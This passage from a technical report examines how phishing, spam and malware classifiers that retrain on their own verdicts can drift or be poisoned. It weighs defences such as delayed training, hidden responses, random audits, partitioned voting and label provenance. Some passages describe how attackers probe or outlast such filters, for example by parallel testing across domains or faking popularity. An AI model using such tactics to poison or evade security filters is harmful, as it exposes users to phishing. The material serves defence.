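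RONI can fail in the same way. Suppose seven of its 50 test pages come from a new phishing kit but are labelled harmless because an earlier model missed them. An analyst finds another page from the kit and correctly labels it as phishing. A model trained on that page classifies the other seven as phishing, which RONI counts as seven new errors. That is more than the 6.8 caused by the least damaging kind of dictionary message, so RONI rejects the analyst's example. A page from the same kit wrongly labelled harmless would cause no apparent errors, so RONI would accept it.

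Drift detectors can fail in a similar way. Pages from the kit look unusual at first, so the detector may send some to analysts. But if enough others enter the training set labeled harmless, new pages from the kit will resemble them, and the detector will stop sending them to analysts. The same thing happened to the traffic detector in the gradual-poisoning experiments. Robust statistics such as ANTIDOTE's medians don't solve this, because they can't identify a wrong label that most similar examples share.

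A filter's average catch rate can hide a growing error. Even if the filter catches 90% of wrong labels, the error for one kit can keep growing if all the missed labels come from that kit.

An operator could instead fit the filter only once, to carefully checked data, so that later verdicts can't change it. Concept drift would then make more and more legitimate sites look unusual. If the filter went from wrongly removing 1% of legitimate samples to removing 3%, it would discard about 300,000 legitimate samples in the ten-million-sample example to catch the same 9,000 poisoned ones. To update the filter safely, the operator needs new reference data whose labels didn't come from the model.

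## Does delaying feedback help?

Two kinds of delay can help. With a training delay, the operator holds back new data until people have had time to correct its labels. This lowers the final error only if somebody corrects them during the wait. With a response delay, the operator waits before doing anything an outsider could notice, so that an attacker can't easily tell which action had an effect. Response delays have better experimental support, although the best experiment took place on Instagram and did not involve poisoning.

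### What waiting does to the loop

Suppose every label waits *d* extra rounds before it enters training. The loop model becomes

*e*(*t* + 1) = *g* × *e*(*t* − *d*) + *p*

where *e*(*t*) is the share of wrong labels in round *t*, and *g* and *p* are the loop gain and the newly added errors, as before.

Delaying feedback slows both the growth of the error and the recovery from it, but doesn't change where the error settles or stop runaway growth. Once the error stops changing, *e*(*t* + 1) equals *e*(*t* − *d*), so the final level is still *p*/(1 − *g*). With *d* = 3, each pass through the loop takes four rounds instead of one, so growth and recovery take four times as long. At a gain of 1.1, an error doubles about every 29 rounds instead of about every 7. At a gain of 0.9, the error takes about 26 rounds to halve after an attack ends, instead of 6.6.

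Now suppose reports and reviews fix 10% of the remaining wrong labels in each round of waiting. After *d* rounds, 0.9^*d* of the wrong labels remain, and both the gain and the new errors are multiplied by the same factor. The table starts from a gain of 1.1 and *p* = 1%.

| Rounds of waiting | Doubling time without corrections | Wrong labels left after corrections | Gain with corrections | Error settles at |
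|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 rounds | 100% | 1.10 | Never settles |
| 1 | 15 rounds | 90% | 0.99 | 90% |
| 2 | 22 rounds | 81% | 0.89 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 29 rounds | 73% | 0.80 | 3.7% |
| 7 | 58 rounds | 48% | 0.53 | 1.0% |

These figures are optimistic because some errors, such as those for a new phishing kit, go unreported. Unreported errors are not corrected, and they keep doubling every 29 rounds when feedback is delayed by three rounds.

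### How long labels take to settle

How long to wait depends on how quickly labels improve, and antivirus labels may never settle completely. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) had 14,423 Windows program files rescanned daily for 396 days and compared the labels from 65 antivirus products. Users had first submitted the files to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018, and about half were flagged by at least one product that day.

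The products changed their labels 2.57 million times. About 68% of the changes were part of glitches in which a product switched its label and switched back the next day. About two-thirds of all changes coincided with an update to the product's model, so vendors' retraining keeps changing labels however long an operator waits.

On day 1, 9.37% of the files had labels that none of the 65 products would change again during the study, and the share was the same on day 50. It matches the 1,352 files that no product ever flagged. Among files that at least one product ever flagged, almost none had settled labels after seven weeks.

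Requiring multiple detections made the verdicts much steadier than waiting did. When a single detection was enough to call a file malicious, the verdict changed at some point during the study for 41.6% of files. Requiring two detections cut this to 3.1%, and any threshold from 2 to 31 kept it below 10%. Verdicts were unstable again at very high thresholds, changing for 45.0% of files at a threshold of 50. But Zhu and colleagues stress that a steady verdict isn't necessarily correct.

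Waiting can still make labels more accurate. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) found that malware detection improved mostly in the first 30 days, although some malware families remained poorly detected for much longer.

For URLs, a short delay may produce better labels than a long one. In *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports*, Choo, Nabeel and colleagues (2022) found that scanners often did badly when a URL first appeared and reached their highest F1 score around the fifth day. Waiting longer can make a label less accurate if the page changes. For example, if the operator records a phishing page on a hacked site in week one and the owner then cleans the site, a scan in week three may correctly find nothing wrong, but "benign" would be the wrong label for the recorded page.

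Whole domains can take longer to be blocklisted. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) studied 690,502 phishing domains and measured the time from registration to blocklisting. The median was 16.3 days for domains that attackers had registered themselves and 86 days for legitimate domains that attackers had compromised. The 86 days probably include time when the site was still clean, so a "harmless" label may have been right when the operator recorded it.

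An operator who treated every unlisted two-week-old domain as harmless would therefore mislabel more than half of the attackers' own domains. The true share could be higher, because Lim and colleagues drew their sample from blocklists, which leaves out any phishing domain that every list missed. Many of the domains that MANTIS was first to submit to VirusTotal reached five detections only over the next two months, which also suggests a long lag.

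These delays are a reason to hold back "harmless" labels for longer than "harmful" ones, since many wrong "harmless" labels will be on phishing domains that nobody has found yet. Experts who labelled URLs by hand for Choo and colleagues accepted one as benign only if it showed no malicious signs and had been operating for at least three months. "Harmful" labels also need some delay, because the owner of a wrongly blocked shop needs time to notice and complain.

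### Blocking now and training later

Waiting weeks would make blocking useless against most phishing. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) checked 286,237 phishing URLs every 30 minutes after they appeared in a feed run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group. The median page lasted another 5.46 hours, although a minority of long-lived pages raised the average to 54 hours. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist built into several major browsers, caught only 18.4% of the URLs, and took 4.5 days on average to detect them.

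*Sunrise to Sunset* tracked phishing attacks on one brand's customers and found an average of 21 hours between the first and last victim's visit. Detection came about nine hours after the first visit. On those averages, a block can protect people for around 12 hours, so a delay of even half a day would waste most of its value.

An operator can avoid this conflict by keeping the live verdict separate from the training label. The system blocks a suspicious page immediately and stores a copy with its features, the date and the verdict. The copy is needed because the original will probably have disappeared before a reviewer looks at it. If a reviewer or the site's owner later corrects the verdict, the operator changes both the blocklist and the stored label. The page enters the training data only after the delay.

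The main drawback of delaying feedback is that the model lags behind concept drift. With a seven-day delay, even a newly retrained model is trained only on data at least a week old. Phishing attacks in Google's data rarely lasted more than a few days, so the model would usually be trained on a campaign only after it had ended. Staff can partly compensate by writing temporary rules that block a new campaign's pages immediately without supplying training labels.

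### Guarantees based on when an attack starts

A training delay also forces an attacker to start earlier. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, measure attacks by time instead of by the number of poisoned examples, which is hard to limit when anyone can submit more. They use two measures:

- Earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection.
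- Duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

If an attacker poisons data from July to September and collection ends in December, the earliness is six months and the duration is three, counting the first and last months in full.

Both measures assume that attackers can't directly set the dates on their examples. A domain's registration date is a poor choice because an attacker can buy an old domain. The date the operator first saw the example is safer.

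By these definitions, a six-month delay fully protects against any attack with an earliness of six months or less, because none of the poison has reached the model. It also leaves the model six months out of date. Wang and Feizi propose a less drastic defence called temporal aggregation. Each month, the operator trains a new model on the latest *n* months of data, and the latest *k* models vote on each case, so recent data influence only some of the votes.

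Suppose 24 models vote, each trained on a single month, and an attack began eight months ago. The attacker could have influenced at most eight models. If 13 of the other 16 classify a page as phishing and three as harmless, the worst possible result is 13 votes to 11, and the page is still blocked. Even if all the clean models agree, the guarantee ends after about 12 months, when the attacker may have influenced half the votes.

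An attack that lasts τ months can affect up to τ + *n* − 1 models, because each model's training data cover *n* months. With *n* = 1, a one-month attack affects one model. With *n* = 12, it can affect 12, which is half of the 24 votes.

The researchers tested this on 191,939 HuffPost headlines published over 71 months, which the models had to sort into 41 news categories. With 24 models, each trained on a single month, the guarantee covered a sizable share of the test headlines for attacks that had started up to 8–11 months earlier, or had lasted up to 6–9 months. The duration figures are lower because the attack could have happened at any time, so the attacker can choose which models to influence. The task was hard even without an attack. A model trained on the latest month classified only 54.1% of headlines correctly, and the researchers used this as the baseline for judging what counted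 as a sizable share.

Using more voters reduced accuracy only mildly, but older data can be much less useful for fast-changing subjects. When the researchers trained a single model on the latest 12 months of data instead of just the latest month, its accuracy fell from 59.0% to 25.6% on world news but rose from 52.3% to 62.3% on travel. Phishing is probably more like world news than travel in this respect, so an operator would have to test how many old models could vote before they did more harm than good.

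A feedback loop can also break the duration guarantee, which assumes that data collected after the attack ends are clean. If a model poisoned in September labels October's pages, its mistakes carry October dates even though the attacker has stopped. The earliness guarantee still holds, because every error the attack causes appears after the attack began. But it would fail if the operator used the newest model to relabel old data. The headline experiment had neither problem, since its labels were the categories under which HuffPost had published the articles.

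### Attackers who can outlast a wait

A fixed delay before training works best against attackers who need quick results. A phisher who uses a domain immediately will attract reports, which can be used to correct the domain's label in time. But an attacker who only wants to poison the model can publish harmless pages. These have no victims to report them, so their labels may still be uncorrected when the delay ends.

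Requiring a signal to last longer may not make it much harder to fake. Galloway and colleagues raised a domain's rank with artificial lookups that were easy to produce. A rule that required 30 days of popularity would only make an attacker send them for longer.

Randomizing the delay could make it harder for an attacker to deliver poison just before a particular retraining round, when it does the most damage to a model with a fixed window. But an attacker who sends poison continuously doesn't need to know the schedule, so this would do little to stop a long campaign.

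### Hiding the response

Facebook combined fast blocking with delayed discovery. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, describe a system that checked 25 billion actions a day for spam, phishing and other abuse. They divide an attack into four phases:

1. In Attack, the system hasn't noticed the attack.
2. In Detect, it has noticed and is preparing a response.
3. In Defense, the response is working and the attacker hasn't realised.
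4. In Mutate, the attacker has realised and is changing tactics.

Facebook tried to shorten the Attack and Detect phases and lengthen the Defense and Mutate phases. One method was to let a suspected phishing account see its own messages while hiding them from everyone else. This stopped the harm immediately and delayed the attacker's discovery of the block.

Facebook did not delay its own learning. Simple counts from past checks became available to later checks within 10 to 15 milliseconds, more complex features took up to a day, and some models trained continuously. Stein and colleagues argue that speed can matter more than accuracy because attacks spread quickly through a social network. In their example, a phishing campaign had been growing for eight hours before the system detected it. This is a good reason to block attacks quickly, but it doesn't address the risk that a model will train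 on its own mistakes just as quickly. The paper also doesn't compare hidden responses with visible ones, so it documents what Facebook did without showing how well hiding responses worked.

*Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) compared delayed with immediate feedback in an experiment on Instagram. It studied five services that promised to make customers more popular. Customers handed over their passwords, and the services used their accounts to follow other people and like their posts.

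The researchers, two of whom worked at Facebook, Instagram's owner, set a daily activity limit for each network that the services used. On networks shared with ordinary users, the limit was the level that only 1% of those users exceeded. For six weeks, Instagram blocked actions above the limit for one-tenth of accounts. For another tenth, it allowed the extra follows and removed them a day later. A further tenth was the control group.

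The services reacted immediately to blocked follows, reducing their activity to below the limit and then probing to find where it was. They didn't react to delayed removals, even when the researchers extended these to 90% of accounts for about a week. When the researchers then switched to blocking, the services cut back.

Over the following months, Instagram kept blocking likes and removing follows after a delay. All the services eventually moved their likes to other networks that the blocks did not cover. One business later moved its follows back to the original network, where Instagram was still removing them.

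This is strong evidence that attackers adapt less when they can't see a response, because it comes from a live platform and includes a control group. However, the researchers tested delayed removal only on follows, and the broad test was short. The services were also trying to stay under a fixed limit, not to influence a model's training data. DeKoven and colleagues could reverse a follow a day later with little harm, but a victim can't take back a password given to a phisher. For dangerous domains, Facebook's approach of blocking immediately and hiding the block makes more sense than waiting a day.

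Hiding a verdict is harder for a public blocklist, since an attacker can look up a domain as easily as a mail server can. Delaying the verdict would also leave the list's users unprotected in the meantime. Operators of private filters can hide their responses more easily, but attackers can lose less time to a delay by running tests in parallel. If each verdict takes a week to become visible, testing 14 versions of a page one after another takes 14 weeks, while testing them all at once on separate domains takes one.

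Hidden responses can also weaken a training delay by preventing corrections. The credit union can't complain about a block it doesn't know about, so its wrong label may survive the delay and enter the next training set. A mail server that names the blocklist in its rejection notice gives honest senders a chance to correct a mistake, but it gives spammers the same information. Restricting explanations to proven domain owners wouldn't solve this, because spammers can prove that they own their domains too.

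## How can an operator keep labels independent of the model?

An operator can have people label a sample of items without seeing the model's verdicts, let a few blocked items through to find out what they were, and limit how much any one source affects training. If wrong labels still get in, good records let the operator remove them. Most tests of these measures involve payments, malware files and images, so it is uncertain how much they would help a domain classifier.

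### Random audits and a reference set

The most direct way to get an independent label is to show a reviewer a stored copy of a page without the model's score. A reviewer who sees "98% phishing" before opening the credit union's login page is more likely to agree with the model. The operator also has to choose some pages for review at random, because reviewers who only follow up reports, as Google's did, miss unreported errors.

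The operator can keep a reference set of pages labelled this way out of training and use it to test each new model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that a model's past decisions can affect its validation data as well as its training data. Google's release test had this weakness, which independently labelled test pages would have removed.

The set needs new pages regularly because of concept drift, and some should come from outside the system's usual intake. For example, a random sample of the URLs that reached Google's classifier would have contained almost none of the phishing that Gmail had delivered to inboxes.

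Random audits can easily miss rare errors. If a share *q* of labels is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find none of them is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* = 0.1% and *n* = 1,000, that chance is about 37%.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Chance that 1,000 checks find none | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 37% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | About 30,000 |

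In a training set of ten million pages, 0.01% is 1,000 pages, which could be every page from a new phishing kit. Random samples also contain few harmful items. The payments company Stripe says in *How we built it* that roughly one in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, so a reference set would need about 100,000 randomly chosen payments to include 100 frauds.

Operators can find more errors by checking more labels where errors are likely. Suppose that 0.1% of all labels are wrong, and that new domains account for 10% of the pages but 90% of the wrong labels. The error rate among new domains is then 0.9%, and 500 checks there would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one error. The operator could spend another 500 checks on pages chosen at random from the whole set, in case an attacker has targeted pages that seem safe.

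The malware experiments by Alam and colleagues support targeting, since labelling the apps whose classifications were least certain helped far more than labelling the same number at random. But a targeted audit overstates the overall error rate unless the operator weights each page by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that a page with a 1-in-100 chance counts as 100 pages.

Checking 1,000 pages out of ten million fixes very few labels directly, but an error found this way can lead to others. If a reviewer finds one mislabelled page from the new kit, the operator can search for every page that uses the same files and correct their labels.

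An operator can also test how strongly the model affects its successors. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) proposes adding a little random noise to a model's predictions and checking whether its later predictions change. Suppose the operator raises the scores of a random half of pages by 0.02, and after retraining those pages score 0.01 higher on average than the rest. Half of the increase has carried over to the new model, which is similar to a loop gain of 0.5. In a system like Google's, though, such a small increase would change the labels only of pages near the threshold, so the test would reveal little about high-confidence mistakes.

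### Letting a few blocked items through

Stripe has randomly let through some payments that its fraud model would have blocked, to learn whether they were fraudulent, as Manapat explained in the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. A blocked payment never leads to a dispute, so its true label stays unknown. When a fraudulent payment goes through, the cardholder usually notices and disputes it, which gives Stripe a label that doesn't come from the model. Stripe allowed about 60 days for disputes to arrive before it trained on a payment.

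After a year of blocking, Stripe trained a new model with the same features and method, and it performed much worse. Manapat blamed the missing outcomes for blocked payments more than any change in fraudsters' behaviour, but gave no figures.

In an invented example from the talk, the model scores a million payments from 0 to 100 and would normally block the 100,000 that score above 50. Stripe instead releases a random 5% of those, or 5,000 payments, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so the model's precision is about 80%. Each released payment represents 20 high-scoring payments, so about 80,000 of the high-scoring payments were fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below 50, so recall is about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

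Without the releases, Stripe would have known about only 10,000 of the 90,000 frauds, all of which the old model had missed. A new model trained on that data would learn very little about the kinds of fraud the old model caught. To correct this, Stripe gives each released payment a weight of 20 in training. It can also use the same released payments to test any number of candidate models.

Releasing 5% of everything wastes money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent, so Manapat recommended lowering the chance of release as the score rises. A payment scoring 55 might have a 30% chance, one scoring 65 a 20% chance, and one scoring 100 a chance of 1 in 1,000 or less. Each payment's weight is 1 divided by its chance of release.

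This schedule rarely checks the model's most confident verdicts, which is a drawback for an operator worried about poisoning. It also makes estimates unstable. A released payment that had a 1-in-10,000 chance of release counts as 10,000 payments, and Stripe found that a single such payment could visibly shift its estimates of precision and recall.

The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat advised releasing or blocking each payment session as a whole. A mail provider would probably have to do the same with all the messages in a campaign.

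The best measurements of how well weighting works come from another payments company. Egg (2025), in *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, used it to predict the results of live trials from past data. The trials adjusted payment requests in different ways so that banks would approve more of them. For two versions of the weighting method, the correlation between the estimates and the live results stayed above 0.8 in every week studied. Random variation mostly disappeared once the data included about a million transactions, which smaller operators may not have.

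Egg also used a model to predict the missing outcomes. The predictions correlated negatively with the live results, so they tended to favour the wrong option. This is a reason to be cautious about filling gaps in the data with pseudo-labels, although Adyen's trials concerned payment approval, not fraud.

### Why phishing is harder to release

Letting a suspicious payment through costs relatively little. Stripe says its system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. That is about 1,000 out of a million payments, roughly the same as the number of frauds. So even if the system caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate. A company can also set a budget for the fraud it lets through and repay the businesses that lose money.

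Phishing is different because it harms people who haven't agreed to the experiment, and a refund doesn't recover a stolen password. Releasing 1% of the pages that Google's classifier listed in the first half of 2009 would have exposed people to about 1,650 pages, only about 40 of them harmless at the classifier's measured precision. The operator might not learn much from releasing the phishing pages, since many victims never report phishing.

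Analysing a random sample of blocked items in isolation is safer than releasing them. The operator opens each page on a machine that holds no real user's data, and a reviewer labels the page without seeing the model's score. If the operator records each item's chance of selection, the weighting used for released payments also works here. Releasing a few messages is easier to justify for ordinary spam, because a mistake wastes only a few seconds of the recipient's time.

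Isolated analysis can still produce wrong labels. A phishing page may show harmless content to visitors that look like scanners, and malware may stay inactive on a test machine. A reviewer also can't easily tell whether a newsletter's readers signed up for it.

### Limiting what each source can change

Some wrong labels will get past any audit, so it also helps to limit the damage a few of them can do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data among many models and combines their predictions by vote. A hash function, which is a fixed rule, assigns each example to one model based only on the example's contents. Adding or removing an example therefore changes only one model's training data and at most one vote.

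Suppose 50 models vote on a page, with 35 for phishing and 15 for harmless. Each vote that switches sides narrows the gap by two, so ten switches produce a 25–25 tie. The page's verdict is therefore guaranteed to survive nine added or removed examples, or ten if the system resolves ties in favour of phishing. In general, if the winning class has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the verdict can survive

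(*a* − *b*)/2 changes, rounded down,

when ties go to the winner. When ties go to the runner-up, the operator subtracts 1 from the gap before halving it. Changing an existing example or its label counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing the old version and adding a new one.

When Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, at least half of the test images had a guarantee against more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, the figure was only nine, and on German traffic signs it was 20. The protection is much stronger if an attacker can change labels but can't add examples, because every model can then learn from all the unlabelled images. In that case, at least half of the CIFAR-10 images had a guarantee against more than 300 changed labels.

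*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by using each example to train several models. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is true, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient models.

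The guarantee also limits what retraining can correct, because it applies to correct examples too. If no nine examples can change the verdict on a page, then nine correctly labelled pages from a new phishing kit can't change it either. Each model also trains on only a fiftieth of the data, so if the operator has found 100 pages from the kit, each model gets two of them on average.

### Many false identities

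Deep Partition Aggregation limits the effect of each example, but an attacker can submit many examples. An operator could assign every page from one domain to the same model, so that the domain could change at most one vote, however many pages it supplied.

Attackers can get around this by using more domains, which also weakens Google's cap on URLs per domain. Suppose the system randomly assigns an attacker's 20 domains to the 50 models, and each domain supplies enough poison to control the model it reaches. On average, the domains would reach about 12 of the 35 models that voted for phishing, enough to overturn the verdict. The fake bank campaign in Google's data used hundreds of domains and would have reached almost every model.

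The operator could group sources by something harder to multiply, such as the account that paid for the domains or the network that hosts them. Clustering accounts that behave alike, as researchers did to find fraudulent voters on webmail, could also help. But grouping by network puts harmless sites in the same group as an attacker who uses the same host, and it splits up botnets, which are spread across many networks.

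### Why the guarantee may last only one round

The guarantee compares a model trained on clean data with one trained on the same data with a limited number of changes. But when the system's verdicts become training labels, a few changes in one round can lead to many more in the next.

If an attacker adds nine poisoned examples, the page with a 35–15 vote keeps its verdict, but pages with closer votes have less protection. A 26–24 vote becomes a tie if one model switches sides. If the poison changes the verdicts on 200 close-vote pages and the operator trains on them, the next training set contains 200 wrong labels. These count as 400 changes and are spread across nearly all the models, so the guarantee no longer protects even the 35–15 page, although the attacker submitted only nine examples.

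In principle, the operator could contain the damage by having each model label only its own share of the data for its successor. Poison that reached nine models would then stay in those models and their successors, unless the attacker added more. But each successor would learn from its predecessor's mistakes with only a fiftieth of the data, which could make self-poisoning worse. Training on independent labels avoids this problem but requires far more reviewers.

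### Tracing and removing bad labels

To undo a bad retraining round, an operator has to know where each label came from. A useful record would include the label's source (a model, reviewer, user or outside blocklist), the time it was supplied, the model version involved, and any later correction.

*AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with five other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends recording the origin of data and every change to it. It suggests a cryptographically signed, append-only ledger, in which people can add entries but can't secretly alter old ones. These records would help an operator find which source supplied poisoned data. They can't establish that a label was right, so a model's mistaken verdict could be recorded with a valid signature.

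Recording where labels came from would also help when services share them. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) suggests watermarking model outputs so that later models can avoid training on them. A blocklist operator could more simply mark which entries came from its own analysis and which it copied. If service B copied an entry from service A, A could then avoid treating B's copy as independent confirmation.

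Suppose Google's classifier had gone wrong and nobody had noticed for three weeks. With ten million training pages spread over three months, about 2.3 million would have labels from the faulty model or from successors trained on its verdicts. Deleting those pages would remove the errors, but it would also remove the newest data, which the model most needs to keep up with drift.

Instead, the operator could relabel those pages with the last trusted model and set aside any that the two models label differently. If they disagreed on 2%, that would be about 47,000 pages, and reviewers could check a sample of them. Labels on which the models agree could still be wrong, since the older model may also miss the new phishing kit.

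If the bad labels stayed in the training data, rolling back the model would help only until the next daily retraining, when the new model would learn the same mistakes. The operator also has to remove those labels and restore any features that depend on past verdicts, such as sender reputation scores.

Comparing each new model with a frozen older one can reveal the problem sooner. The retrained model should do better on recent data, because it has had a chance to learn how the data has drifted. If it does worse than the frozen model on independently labelled pages, retraining has probably gone wrong. This comparison would have exposed the failure of DroidEvolver++, the self-updating malware detector. Without independent labels, the operator would know only that the two models disagreed.

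### What governments recommend

The NSA's guidance also advises operators to check data whenever new examples or user feedback enter a model, filter out anomalies before every round of training, and audit training data regularly. It recommends combining several models, since poisoned data may affect only some of them. When a dataset lists web addresses instead of storing the content, it recommends storing a hash of the content, a short code that changes if the content does. Without the hash, an operator might not notice that someone had bought an expired domain and replaced a page that a reviewer had approved.

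The traffic-detector experiments showed that an attacker can poison a model gradually, by a few per cent a week. The NSA suggests that gradual changes in performance are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. That may be true of most incidents, but it could mislead an operator facing a patient attacker. An operator who assumed that every slow decline was drift might retrain more often, and so take in poisoned data faster.

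In March 2026 Australia's cyber security agency revised its guidance, with support from agencies in seven other countries, including the NSA. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new sections on quarantining outside data and testing models' performance. The full text, published in New Zealand as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, says performance tests can be especially important for models that keep learning. It adds that a comparison is invalid if the reference data are poisoned too. It also recommends keeping a registry of model versions that have passed testing, which would give an operator a version to roll back to.

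Both documents mainly address tampering and data from outside. Neither explains what to do when a model supplies labels for its own successor, and neither measures how much its recommendations reduce poisoning. The evidence for the main measures therefore varies a great deal:

| Measure | Measured benefit | Official advice |
|---|---|---|
| Independent labels for a targeted sample | Better malware detection than with a random sample of the same size | Regular audits of training data |
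| Random release with weighting | Estimates closely tracked live payment trials, as Egg reports; Manapat gives no before-and-after figures for fraud | None specific to this method |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | Proven guarantees for one training round, tested on images | Combine several models |
| Protected reference data | No figures in the guidance | Recommended by NCSC-NZ |
| Records of where labels came from | No figures in the guidance | Signed, append-only records |
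| Rollback to an earlier model | No figures in the guidance | A registry of approved versions, but no rollback procedure |
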